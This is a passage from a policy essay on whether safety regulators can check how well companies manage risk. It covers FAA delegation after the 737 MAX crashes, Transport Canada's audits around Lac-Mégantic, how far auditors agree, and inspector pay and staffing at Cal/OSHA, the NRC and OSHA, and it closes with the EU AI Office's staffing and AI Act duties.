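The FAA could not easily do the work alone. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The additional employees would number more than eight times OSHA's federal enforcement staff. A manufacturer's engineers also understand a new system before anyone else, so the agency would have to learn from them even if it made every decision itself.

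After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed an advisory committee, which reported in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and recommended keeping delegation. Supporters of delegation can point out that no passenger died in an accident aboard an American airliner between February 2009 and April 2018, and that the FAA delegated certification work throughout. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed to that safety record, but it is still hard to reconcile with a claim that delegation generally fails.

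The FAA itself also made some of the worst decisions about the MAX. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed before the software was ready.

Congress kept delegation but reformed it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say over which employees a manufacturer may choose to represent the agency, introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees, and protected the employees' right to speak to the FAA directly.

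### What reliable outside audit requires

Companies can pay for audits without choosing the auditors. They could pay a fee into a central fund, though the plants in Gujarat did not have to, and the regulator could assign auditors from an accredited list. The regulator would also have to set a realistic price, because an auditor who is paid less than the work costs will skip some of it, even if appointed independently.

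Random rechecks would need few people where the industry is small. BSEE receives about 17 audits a year. If it repeated one in five at 1,000 hours each, two or three inspectors could do the work. None of the three arrangements requires the regulator to recheck audits at random. The auditors must not know in advance which audits the regulator will repeat, or they will save their best work for those.

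Auditors also need a duty to report to the regulator. American offshore audit findings reach BSEE through the operator, and British verifiers had no duty to approach the HSE. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on the company to pass on bad news. However, employees may tell an auditor less if they know that everything they say will go to the government. A reasonable compromise would be for auditors to send their final report to the regulator and the company at the same time, report any immediate danger at once, and keep ordinary conversations private.

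The regulator still needs people who can recognise a poor audit. BSEE's staff spotted the repeated praise and the shallow corrections by comparing 50 reports, which takes patience more than engineering knowledge. Omissions are much harder to notice. A report on the Richmond refinery could have been thorough about everything except the hot carbon-steel pipes, and only a reader who knew about sulphidation corrosion would have noticed that they were missing.

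The regulator's staff who read audit reports need to keep inspecting plants themselves, or their knowledge will go out of date. A regulator that relies on auditors can therefore manage with far fewer inspectors, but it still needs almost as wide a range of skills. It needs people who understand corrosion, control systems and how operators behave under pressure, whether it oversees 20 refineries or 200.

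## Whether inspectors can judge the quality of management

An expert inspector, a generalist with a good list of questions and an outside auditor can all find a relief valve that nobody has tested. Working out why is harder. A technician may have made a single mistake, or managers may have decided that tests can wait whenever production is busy. If managers made that decision, other equipment has probably gone untested too, including equipment the inspector never sees.

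People who want expert regulators assume that skilled inspectors can judge the quality of management reliably enough to act on that judgement. OSHA mostly avoids this judgement by using standard questions, and a regulator that relies on outside auditors leaves it to them.

### Two hundred overdue repairs

Suppose an inspector finds 200 overdue safety repairs at a plant that had 40 a year earlier. The maintenance manager says a long shutdown took up the crew's time, and expects to catch up by spring. The inspector has to decide whether the backlog is temporary or management has chosen to let repairs slip. Making that judgment takes knowledge of the technology and of how organisations fail, skill in interviewing people and sampling records, and the standing to challenge senior managers.

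Technical knowledge helps the inspector sort the overdue repairs by danger, since ten overdue relief valves matter more than 190 overdue light fittings. It also helps the inspector notice what is missing from the list. The CSB found that Chevron had cut back the recommended pipe replacement at Richmond, so the pipe left in place might never have appeared as an overdue repair. An inspector who understood the corrosion would also have asked for rejected and reduced recommendations.

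Someone who knows how organisations fail will look at when the jobs in the backlog date from and whether their number is falling. A shutdown leaves a bulge of jobs from the same few months, which shrinks when the crew returns. If 30 new repairs come in each month and the crew completes 45, a backlog of 200 jobs will be gone in about 13 months. If the crew completes only 28, the backlog will never clear, and whoever set the size of the crew has in effect chosen to run the plant with a permanent backlog. Other bad signs are supervisors approving delays that used to need an engineer's signature, and managers earning a bonus for the number of repairs they close, which favours the easy ones.

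The manager may offer the tidiest files, so the inspector should pick some at random. If 20 of the 200 postponements had no risk review, a random sample of 20 files would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector should also talk to technicians without their supervisor in the room, and ask which repair worries them most and what happened when they reported it. A technician may be mistaken or have a grievance, so the inspector has to check the answer against the records.

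Repairs are often late because of decisions made above the maintenance manager, by the people who set the budget. The inspector needs access to those people and the confidence to tell a director that a two-month shutdown does not explain repairs that are 18 months late. The inspector's superiors must also be willing to back the inspector if the director complains.

A deliberate maintenance backlog may be good management, because a plant can sensibly leave minor jobs until the next shutdown. The inspector has to find out whether someone with enough knowledge and authority considered the danger of delaying the work before deciding to wait.

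### From the written rule to a rating

Official guidance breaks this judgement into steps, so it depends less on instinct. The Joint Research Centre's guide and the HSE's assessments, both described earlier, start with the company's documents and then test them on site.

Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates Canadian railways, follows a similar sequence but makes three separate judgements at the end. *TSB Recommendation R14-05* describes them in a running record of the department's dealings with the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), the country's accident investigator, which publishes the document. A railway's safety management system is compliant if it contains what the regulations require, and implemented if staff follow its procedures in their daily work. Its effectiveness is the degree to which those procedures produce the desired result.

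A runaway train in Quebec in 2013 shows how far apart these judgements can be. The driver, working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), parked a train of crude oil overnight on a slope at Nantes and left the lead engine running. After the engine caught fire and was shut down, air leaked slowly from the locomotives' brakes until the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people.

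An inspector assessing how MMA parked its trains could have started with the company's documents. Its instructions called for nine hand brakes on a train of that size and a test to show that the brakes would hold it. MMA had also written a risk assessment for running trains with one person. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, MMA did not identify parking by a lone driver as a risk in that assessment, because the existing rules already covered parking.

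Inspectors would have learned more from interviews. MMA's training for lone drivers did not review the parking rules, and the driver at Nantes did not perform the brake test properly. An inspector could have asked several drivers to explain the test step by step. The hand brakes have to hold the train by themselves, and a test done with the air brakes on doesn't show whether they can.

The inspector could then have gone to Nantes in the evening to watch a lone driver park a train. MMA had never checked how its lone drivers did this there. The TSB later surveyed the railway's practice and found that lone drivers sometimes applied fewer hand brakes than the minimum, while two-person crews met the minimum more consistently.

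To judge effectiveness, the inspector would have had to find out whether nine hand brakes were enough. TSB tests showed that they were not. On the night of the accident, the hand brakes supplied about 48,600 pounds of braking force, a third of the 146,700 pounds needed to hold the train on the slope. The locomotives' air brakes made up the difference until the air leaked out.

The inspector could therefore have rated the procedure as written down, poorly implemented and ineffective. If every driver had applied nine brakes, implementation would have been rated higher, but the train could still have run away. An inspector who thought to ask for a brake test could have found this out, so effectiveness was easier to measure here than the word suggests. The inspector would have found it harder to judge why MMA's managers had never checked.

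### What Canada's regulator checked

Before the accident, Transport Canada had noticed recurring problems at MMA, and its audits going back to 2003 had recorded weaknesses in how the company assessed risks. When MMA planned to run trains with one person, the department insisted on a risk assessment and reviewed it, but did not check that the company had carried out the measures it promised, even though the department's regional inspectors had concerns. The TSB concluded that long gaps between audits, their limited scope and a lack of follow-up had left the department unaware of how weak MMA's safety management system was. Inspectors and auditors had recognised much of the problem, so the failure was partly that the department did not use their judgement.

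Canada's Auditor General, who audits government departments for Parliament, reported in 2013 that Transport Canada had completed or nearly completed 14 audits in three years, 26 percent of its own minimum. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Oversight of Rail Safety* describes the findings and the department's replies. The Auditor General found that the department had ten auditors. In 2009 the department had estimated that it needed 20 to audit each of 31 federal railways once every three years, or about two years of one auditor's time for each railway.

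The department disputed that count. Luc Bourdon, its head of rail safety, told members of Parliament that the ten were only those with a particular designation on their identity cards, and that about 77 percent of inspectors were qualified, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. On the Auditor General's count, the department had half the auditors it wanted but did about a quarter of the audits, so a lack of qualified people explains only part of the shortfall. If Bourdon was right, it explains even less. The department's deputy minister said the problem was staff management and had nothing to do with the budget.

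The audit reports that the Auditor General reviewed contained no assessment of whether the railways had put their safety management systems into practice effectively. Most of the inspection files showed that inspectors had found physical defects but had not considered whether a failing in the safety management system had caused them.

Transport Canada hired its inspectors mainly from the railways, so many of them presumably knew trains and track well. But they had little training in auditing a management system, and few had gone beyond finding broken parts to examine why the company had left them unrepaired. This suggests that hiring engineers from the industry is not enough to enable a regulator to judge management.

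After Lac-Mégantic, the TSB asked the department to audit railways often enough and deeply enough to confirm that their systems worked. Transport Canada dealt with frequency first:

| Period | Audits of safety management systems | What auditors assessed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 to 2011–12 | 14 | Narrow parts of the system |
| April 2016 to December 2020 | 126, covering every federally regulated railway | Compliance and implementation |
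| 2021–22 | 14 comprehensive, 2 targeted and 4 follow-up | Effectiveness in the 2 targeted audits |
| 2025–26 (planned) | 12 | Compliance, implementation and effectiveness |

The 126 audits came close to a test of whether more audits would be enough. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021) found that the audits still checked only whether railways complied with the regulations. The department could not show that its audits and inspections had made railways safer, and it did not use audit findings to decide where to send its inspectors. For instance, one audit found that a railway could not show that it gave employees the skills they needed, which would have been a good reason to watch those employees at work.

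Audits also remained a small part of the department's activity. In 2019–20 its 149 rail safety staff completed 40,530 inspections and 19 audits. An inspection may cover only one crossing or piece of equipment, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in effort. Yet the deputy minister had defended auditing in 2014 by saying that "we will never have enough people to look everywhere all the time".

Transport Canada finished its first two audits of effectiveness in March 2022, at two national railways. It chose to examine cases where trains moved beyond the track they had permission to use, because these events kept happening and inspectors could seldom observe them directly. The auditors found that staff lacked adequate direction for investigating such events and that the companies were not evaluating whether their own procedures worked. The department had already audited every large railway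 at least once. The Railway Association of Canada, which represents the companies, had told the Transportation Safety Board in 2019 and 2021 that audits generally confirmed that the required processes were effective.

Auditors who looked for ineffective management found it within two audits. The department had developed a method and then, in early 2022, a set of indicators, and it trained its auditors to use them that spring. This suggests that earlier auditors had lacked instructions and tools as much as ability. Nobody reported an independent check of the new judgements, so it is unclear whether they were correct.

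The number of audits has since become a concern again. Transport Canada planned 12 audits for 2025–26, out of 37,185 rail safety activities. At that rate, auditing 75 railways would take just over six years, longer than the five years the department had promised. The department is developing shorter inspections of safety management systems to supplement the audits.

In March 2026 the TSB rated Transport Canada's response to its recommendation "Unsatisfactory". The department was still revising its regulations and its way of assessing effectiveness, and had not shown how the new tools would make railways safer. The railways' association had made the opposite complaint in February, writing that audits concentrate on administrative issues and that companies learn nothing new about safety from them. It pointed out that the freight accident rate had fallen 16 percent since 2015, and credited investment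 and safety culture. Neither side can show how much of the fall is due to audits.

### How often two auditors agree

Inspectors may find weaknesses at every company they visit and still be poor judges, if another inspector would have found different ones. *Health and safety management system audit reliability pilot project* (2003) tested whether assessors agree. Two industrial hygienists with similar training spent a day at each of four very different organisations and separately scored the same 102 items on a six-point scale. The items covered employee participation, training, controls and communication.

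The correlation between the two auditors' scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.54 at the four sites, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Squaring these figures shows that one auditor's scores accounted for only 4 to 29 percent of the variation in the other's. Their average scores differed significantly at two of the four sites, and their scores on individual topics differed significantly in seven of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 16 at the usual 5 percent threshold. The auditors agreed most about training and communication, and least about controls and employee participation.

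These results are discouraging, but the study was very small, and one unusually strict auditor could have produced much of the difference in average scores. The correlations measure whether two auditors saw the same strengths and weaknesses within one organisation. A regulator deciding which of 75 railways to visit needs auditors to rank the companies in roughly the same order, and four sites are too few to test whether they would. Both auditors also had only a single day, much less than a specialist team spends at a refinery.

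Other research has done little to fill the gap. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, reviewed work on both process safety and ordinary workplace safety in *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (2005). The Institute's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how* reports that agreement between auditors was "surprisingly low" in the few cases where anyone had measured it. The reviewers later updated their search and found the same. WorkSafeBC's *Inter-rater Reliability Assessment of an Audit Tool for OH&S Management Systems* describes another test, again with two auditors, in four departments of a health authority. In 2017, Yamin, Parker and colleagues still noted in *Self-audit of lockout/tagout in manufacturing workplaces* that few audit tools had been tested this way.

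Auditors are unlikely to agree on a score if they audit in different ways. *A descriptive study of the OHS management auditing methods* compared 17 methods used in Ontario's public sector and found wide variation and some departures from international auditing standards. In Canadian rail, the Auditor General found that auditors had used the standard checklist in only six of 24 audits. Transport Canada first reported that 19 of its 26 audits in 2016–17 were comprehensive and seven were targeted. A year later it changed the figures to 23 and three, because staff had interpreted the two terms differently.

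The evidence that ratings predict accidents is even weaker. Transport Canada's audits had found weak risk assessment at MMA ten years before the Lac-Mégantic disaster, but that means little unless we know how many other railways had equally poor audits and no disaster. The TSB made findings about safety management systems in 37 rail investigations between 2010 and 2025, but it investigates railways after something has gone wrong. To learn whether bad management predicts accidents, researchers would also need ratings of companies that had no accidents.

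### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can argue that management quality is hard to observe, that companies can make it look better for a visit, and that inspectors disagree about what they see. If so, a grade for management will often be wrong, and people will trust it anyway.

Transport Canada's experience supports the claim that management is hard to observe. Canadian railways have had to run safety management systems since 2001, yet two decades later the department found no established indicators of whether they worked and had to create its own. But managers' decisions leave evidence that inspectors can examine. Eight months before the Lac-Mégantic accident, MMA had repaired the engine that later caught fire with a material that wasn't strong enough. A standard repair would have cost more and kept the locomotive out of service when traffic was growing. On the trip before the accident, another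 driver reported that the engine was surging, but the company left it at the head of the train.

An inspector who compared the repair record with the drivers' reports could have seen that the company was choosing to run a faulty engine. But the inspector would have needed luck to pick that locomotive in the few days between the first report and the fire. Recurring faults are a better target because they give inspectors many chances to find the same decision.

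Another problem is that companies can stage evidence for inspectors, most easily documents. After Transport Canada's audits, some railways corrected their faults by updating a list of rules or writing a procedure for risk assessment. Managers can also coach employees before an interview. They would find it much harder to fake several years of maintenance records that match the equipment, the purchase orders and what night-shift workers remember. A company that keeps all of these consistent has done much of the work of running a real system. Staging is therefore mainly a reason to distrust short visits based on documents, and to make some visits unannounced.

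Disagreement between inspectors is the best-supported part of the sceptics' case. Regulators can reduce it by averaging several independent judgements. If two inspectors' scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k inspectors is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, a regulator would need to average the ratings of four inspectors at the site where the two hygienists agreed most and 16 at the site where they agreed least. No agency can afford to send 16 people to score the same items. Giving inspectors more time, clearer definitions and practice on the same cases would be a cheaper way to raise r, the agreement between them. The HSE's specialists also discuss their conclusions before deciding whether a fault is serious, which should catch some individual mistakes. But a confident colleague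 may sway the others, so each specialist should write down their ratings before the discussion.

Whether unreliable grades mislead depends on how the regulator uses them. Lynda Robson, one of the reviewers at the Institute for Work & Health, considers agreement between auditors a minor concern when an audit is only an initial assessment. It matters when people use audits to track a company's progress or certify its quality. An inspector who discovers that nobody has tested the hand brakes can order a test without scoring the company's management. If two inspectors find different faults, both real, sending the second inspector was worthwhile.

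The sceptics have a stronger case when a company's permission to operate depends on an overall verdict, as it does when the HSE accepts or rejects an offshore safety case. Requiring the company to prove its claims can make such a verdict easier. In *TSB Recommendation R22-03*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asks Transport Canada to require the Canadian Pacific Railway to demonstrate that its system can identify hazards and that its remedies work. An inspector still has to judge the demonstration, but finding a gap in a company's evidence is usually easier than gathering the evidence.

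### A study that could settle it

Researchers could measure how closely inspectors agree by sending two teams separately to the same sites, with neither team knowing the other's findings. The sites should range from simple depots to refineries. If each visit takes 200 hours, the second team would need 20,000 hours to cover 100 sites, or about a year's work for 13 inspectors. The first ratings could come from the thousands of ordinary visits that Seveso authorities already make each year, although the authorities would have to agree on a common scale.

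Testing whether inspectors' ratings predict serious accidents would take longer because such accidents are rare. Suppose that each year 0.5 percent of well-rated sites and 1 percent of poorly rated sites had a serious accident, roughly in line with the EPA's figures. With equal numbers of each, researchers would need about 9,400 site-years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or more than nine years of following 1,000 sites. If they counted smaller leaks that were ten times as common, one year would be enough. They would also have to allow for the hazards at each site, because a badly run warehouse may have fewer leaks than a well-run refinery.

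However, good inspections would distort this comparison. If inspectors rated a plant poorly and then made it improve, it might have no accident, and the rating would look wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning sites to a specialist team, a generalist with standard questions or an outside auditor, each given the same number of hours. They could then count leaks in each group over the following years. Engineers who did not know who had inspected each site could also judge how serious the reported faults were. This would compare the three approaches directly, even if the ratings were inaccurate.

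A cheaper test could use past accidents. Researchers could collect the records that an inspector might have seen before each accident, remove the names and mix them with records from similar companies that had no accident. Inspectors with different backgrounds would then say which companies worried them and why. They would probably recognise Lac-Mégantic or Texas City, so the researchers would have to use less famous cases. The test would leave out interviews and site visits, but it could show within months whether engineers, trained auditors and generalists notice different things in a file.

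## Whether governments can hire, train and keep such inspectors

Even if a trial showed which inspectors do best, a government would still have to employ them. An engineer who can spot a corroded pipe from a refinery's records can usually earn more at the refinery. The case for an expert regulator fails if such engineers won't work for the state. Standard questions and outside audits suit a government that struggles to recruit because they require fewer of these engineers, but both still depend on a few people who know plants well.

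### What California paid

In 2012 the employees at Chevron's Richmond refinery who would have dealt with an inspector earned an average of $187,630 a year, according to the CSB. Cal/OSHA's process safety inspectors averaged $100,536, or 46 percent less. Contra Costa County's engineers and their supervisor averaged $96,875, and the EPA's inspectors averaged $125,000. These figures leave out bonuses, pensions and health insurance. The CSB chose which jobs to compare, and the refinery group probably included senior people, so the gap between engineers of the same age may have been smaller.

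The state used a fee on refineries to pay for at least 15 new posts, but it kept a long-standing cap on the salaries of associate safety engineers, who carry out the inspections. In November 2014 the Board recommended a pay system that could attract and retain enough skilled people, with regular comparisons to keep it competitive with refinery pay.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, California said in 2016 that its inspectors' salaries started at $85,500 and rose to $106,968, with benefits worth about another third. In a 2013 survey by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, engineers with less than six years' experience earned about $67,000 and those with more than 30 years about $140,000. The state could therefore pay more than industry for beginners, but not for the veterans an expert regulator most needs. (Californian refineries may pay more than the survey figures.)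 The state's inspection unit had still recruited chemical and mechanical engineers, and inspectors with more than 18 years in refineries, whereas in 2012 only one member of the unit had a technical degree.

In December 2021 Cal/OSHA sent the Board a market survey that found chemical engineers in the petroleum industry earned an average of $138,280, while its own refinery inspectors earned $124,512, or 10 percent less. Cal/OSHA also said its pension was better, at up to 2.5 percent of salary for each year of service, compared with 2 percent in the industry. The Board accepted that the state's pay was competitive and closed the recommendation in April 2022.

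The gap shrank partly because the comparison changed. The 2012 figure covered the people an inspector would meet at one Chevron refinery, while the 2021 figure covered chemical engineers across the industry and was $49,000 lower. Chevron is unlikely to have cut salaries that much. Cal/OSHA's 2021 salaries were still 34 percent below what Chevron paid those people in 2012, before counting any rises at Chevron in between. Cal/OSHA made progress by raising its own average 24 percent in nine years, but the evidence doesn't show that it can compete for the engineers who run a refinery's safety programme.

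When the Board closed the recommendation, it did not record how many of the new posts had been filled. The unit had 27 staff in December 2014, and California does not appear to have published a more recent count. Because salaries are a means of recruiting and keeping qualified inspectors, a list of filled posts, with each inspector's qualifications and years of service, would have been a better test of the recommendation than a salary survey.

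### How the nuclear regulator built its staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the strongest American evidence that a government can employ enough experts. Many of its non-supervisory technical staff earned salaries at the top of the main federal pay scale, between $123,758 and $155,500 in Washington in 2012. The government can also create scientific posts that pay above that scale.

A new NRC inspector needs a degree in engineering or a relevant science, then spends about two years on courses, assessments and simulator exercises. The agency runs a training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, with several simulators that copy the control rooms of the plants it regulates. A qualification board must recommend each candidate before a senior manager certifies them to inspect alone. By comparison, OSHA requires three courses and six inspections before someone can lead an inspection team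 at a chemical plant.

Long training makes it expensive to lose people. If an agency replaces everyone who leaves, a rough rule is:

share of staff in training = share who leave each year × years of training

If training takes two years, an agency that loses 5 percent of its inspectors a year has about 10 percent of them in training at any time. NRC managers expected attrition of 10.8 percent across the whole agency in fiscal 2025, and at that rate about 22 percent of inspectors would be in training.

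The NRC also keeps "resident inspectors" at the plants. Its predecessor began a trial of them in 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 in 1978. The programme grew quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC reports that each plant now has two. Residents can watch night shifts, see whether repairs last and hear what operators complain about, which is harder to do on a week-long visit. Inspectors from regional offices add specialist knowledge.

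The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 gives a total inspection effort of 5,081 staff hours per site in 2025. That is about five times what OSHA spent per refinery during its refinery programme, and the NRC does it every year. If each person works 1,500 productive hours a year, this takes between three and four people per site.

Operators pay for most of this. In fiscal 2026 the annual fee for a power reactor is $5,554,000, or $5,879,000 with the charge for spent fuel and decommissioning, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Operators also pay an hourly rate for the regulator's work on their own plants, including inspections and licence reviews. The annual fee covers other costs, such as research and rule-making. At the 2025 rate of $318 an hour, 5,081 hours would cost about $1.6 million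 per site.

Giving California's 14 refineries the same attention would take about 47 inspectors, compared with six to eleven under the British approach described earlier. Even two resident inspectors at each refinery would require 28 people, one more than Cal/OSHA's whole process safety unit had in 2014, leaving nobody for the state's other 1,686 or so sites. The nuclear model is affordable for a few dozen very dangerous sites with rich owners but impractical for thousands of cold stores and chemical depots.

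### The same agency in 2025 and 2026

The NRC told senators in its *August Senate EPW Request* that it had grown from 2,686 employees in January 2022 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025. The new administration then froze hiring across the government and offered federal employees a "deferred resignation", which let them stop work and stay on the payroll for some months. The NRC let employees in any job apply, and 112 accepted, including seven senior resident inspectors and one resident inspector. If each of the roughly 55 sites has two residents, these eight were about 7 percent of all resident inspectors. By the end of July another 184 employees had left, and the agency had hired 56.

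The NRC continued to lose staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior executives and experts, and added 59. From October 2025 to June 2026 it recorded 357 departures and 72 hires. It made 55 of those hires in the last three months, when about 50 student interns arrived, so it may have recruited very few permanent staff. It expected to end the fiscal year with the equivalent of about 2,453 full-time employees, 12 percent fewer than it had budgeted for.

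A shortage of money does not explain this. Three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, the NRC had committed 68 percent of its fee-based funds and spent 54 percent. Companies cover the agency's budget through fees, but the president and Congress decide how large that budget is and whether the agency may hire.

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 also let the NRC hire directly, set pay more flexibly, and award bonuses for joining and for good performance. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that in two years the agency had used only the bonus power, paying a total of $335,000 to 18 people. The NRC had told the Senate that it made 27 direct hires from October 2024, presumably under older powers. NRC officials told GAO that before using the other new powers, they needed to finish a reorganisation and a new workforce planning system, which has been late several times.

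GAO also found that most of the net loss of about 500 staff came from voluntary retirements. Higher salaries might have kept some of them, and officials said competition from industry had grown. But an employee who can retire on a federal pension and sees colleagues leaving may go even if the pay is good.

So far, total inspection effort has held up better than staff numbers. In the first half of 2026 it came to 2,525 hours per site, almost exactly half the total for all of 2025. Routine "baseline" inspections ran about 8 percent below the 2025 pace, and a government shutdown had already interrupted inspections that year.

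A larger change began on 1 July 2026, when the NRC introduced a revised programme that it expects to cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. If the cut applies to the 2025 total, baseline work would fall from about 3,350 hours per site to 2,080, still twice the length of OSHA's old refinery inspections. A team used to spend 175 hours every year examining a plant's engineering. It will now come every three years, which the NRC calculates as an average of about 58 hours a year.

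The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to the industry's sustained safety record. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the five resident-inspector procedures the agency eliminated had turned up few problems. That is a sensible reason to drop a check, unless companies were behaving well because they expected to be checked. A May 2025 executive order had also directed the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens". An agency that is 12 percent short of staff has an obvious reason to welcome fewer inspections, but this doesn't prove that the NRC cut them because it lacked inspectors.

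The White House's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut 196 posts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to FedScoop. That would leave about 2,600, some 150 more than the NRC expected to fill in 2026, so most of the posts it would abolish are already empty. The cut would hurt the agency later, by preventing it from refilling all of them when it wanted to.

### Losses at OSHA, and older figures from Britain

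OSHA's decline began before 2025 and then accelerated. Barab (2026), a former OSHA official who now writes about workplace safety, discusses a January 2026 report by the Labor Department's Inspector General, which treats the loss of inspectors as a critical problem for the agency. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025. OSHA answered the report with its own year-end counts, which Esola (2026), in *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*, published:

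| End of September | Federal OSHA inspectors |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 750 |
| 2022 | 892 |
| 2023 | 878 |
| 2024 | 812 |
| 2025 | 629 |

The fall from 892 to 629 over three years is a 29 percent decline. If the two sets of figures count the same people, OSHA lost 107 inspectors between June and September 2025. Many federal employees who had accepted deferred resignation left the payroll at the end of September, which may explain the loss.

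David Keeling, the head of OSHA, said in February 2026 that he wanted to start filling 180 inspector vacancies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). Filling them all would return the agency roughly to its 2024 level, but chemical plants would wait longer to benefit. To train 40 of the recruits to lead process safety teams, OSHA would need to give them a total of 240 places on process safety management (PSM) inspections, and it made only 231 such inspections in 2018. Several trainees can join one inspection, but there may not be enough experienced leaders to teach them.

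In Britain, the HSE had about 3,300 staff in June 2012, including 1,381 front-line inspectors who covered ordinary workplaces as well as major hazards. It was well staffed then, but these figures are too old to show whether it has kept its specialists.

The White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which had pressed other agencies to hire experts. The Board was still reviewing recommendations in March 2026. Its budget is about $14 million a year, roughly what the owners of two or three reactors pay the NRC. An agency whose funding is uncertain from year to year will find it hard to persuade experienced investigators to leave secure jobs.

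### Fees and higher salaries

Charging companies for their own regulation can make the regulator reluctant to offend them. The NRC's fee system limits this risk because Congress decides the agency's budget and companies have to pay whether or not they like its findings. In March 2026 the agency proposed to collect $630.3 million in annual fees and $189.4 million in charges for specific work, including inspections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). The annual fee doesn't depend on how long inspectors stay, but the charges for specific work are hourly, which gives a company a reason to complain about every extra day.

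Fees can also tempt a regulator to find faults. The HSE recovers part of its costs through a "fee for intervention", which charges companies that have broken the law for inspectors' time. This seems fair to companies that comply, but it gives the HSE a financial interest in finding breaches. A separate panel should hear disputes, and the income should not affect the budget of the team that made the finding.

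Higher salaries threaten independence less. In 2011 and 2012, the HSE paid its offshore inspectors far more than its onshore specialists. The top offshore grade started at about $134,000, while onshore specialists earned at most about $102,000. A separate pay scale like this lets a government raise pay where it competes with a rich industry for staff, without raising it for everyone.

Closing the pay gap would also have been cheap in California. In 2012, Chevron paid about $87,000 more per person than Cal/OSHA. Matching Chevron's pay for all 27 members of the unit in 2014 would have cost $2.4 million a year, or about $168,000 for each of the state's 14 refineries, before pension contributions. Other state engineers would probably have asked for the same treatment, which may explain the cap better than a lack of money does.

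Bonuses need more care than salaries because managers can use them to reward inspectors who cause no trouble. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency gave some employees frequent special awards, often without enough justification, and that some of the justifications appeared to be copies. Inspectors' pay should depend on their qualifications and on the quality of their work, as judged by another inspector who reads the file, and not on how many faults they find or how quickly companies get their permits.

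The same office found that the NRC had no adequate way of tracking who was qualified for what. Many employees relied on personal reminders to complete their refresher training. A pay scale based on qualifications would be hard to run fairly without better records.

### Borrowing and hiring from companies

A secondment, in which a company lends an engineer for a year or two, could provide skills that a small agency needs only occasionally. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the engineer expects to return to the company and will learn its competitors' secrets in the meantime. The agency should keep seconded engineers away from sites run by their employer or its direct rivals. They could advise inspection teams without leading them, much like newly hired engineers under OSHA's rules. For example, a seconded corrosion engineer could write questions about hot carbon-steel pipes for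 the inspectors to ask. Borrowing from another regulator avoids most of the conflict, but that regulator may also be short of specialists.

Hiring people permanently from industry brings more knowledge and a longer commitment. It has worked at least in part for Cal/OSHA, which hired refinery veterans, and for Transport Canada, whose former railway staff knew trains but had to be trained to audit management. Older engineers may be the easiest to attract, because a public pension and health cover may matter more to them than salary. They also have less reason to please a future employer. In California, however, a retired inspector and spouse get half of their health cover after ten years of service and all of it only after 20, so someone who joins at 55 would have to work until 65 to get half.

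New recruits may still own shares in their old company or have friends there. The NRC bars its employees from holding certain securities, and another report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists violations of that ban among its investigations, so such a rule needs enforcement. Recruits should also stay off their former employer's sites for a few years. A similar delay before inspectors can join a company they have inspected would discourage them from being lenient in the hope of a job, but a long delay would deter good applicants, who may want to return to the industry.

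Inspectors can lose their independence while staying in the same job, because a resident inspector sees the same managers every day and their children may go to the same school. From 1997 the NRC limited a resident's stay at one plant to seven years. In September 2025 it raised the limit to ten, after its staff concluded that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. A longer stay means fewer family moves and lets an inspector learn more about the plant, which should help the agency keep people, but it also allows more time for friendships with managers to grow.

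One remaining safeguard is a rule that resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which NRC (2026) kept when it revised its instructions in June. That week may remind inspectors what a different plant looks like, but it doesn't check their work at their own plant. Visiting teams from the regional offices can do that because they don't know the plant's managers. The NRC has now made some of those team visits smaller and less frequent, less than a year after it allowed residents to stay longer at a site.

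## What the EU AI Office can check with its staff

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The office has to judge how safely companies manage these models. It finds it harder to recruit than most public bodies do, because some of those companies pay engineers more than a million dollars a year. Its unit for the most advanced models has about 40 people. The office's main advantage over OSHA is that it oversees a few dozen companies instead of thousands of plants.

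### What developers have to show

The AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over the model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risks. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

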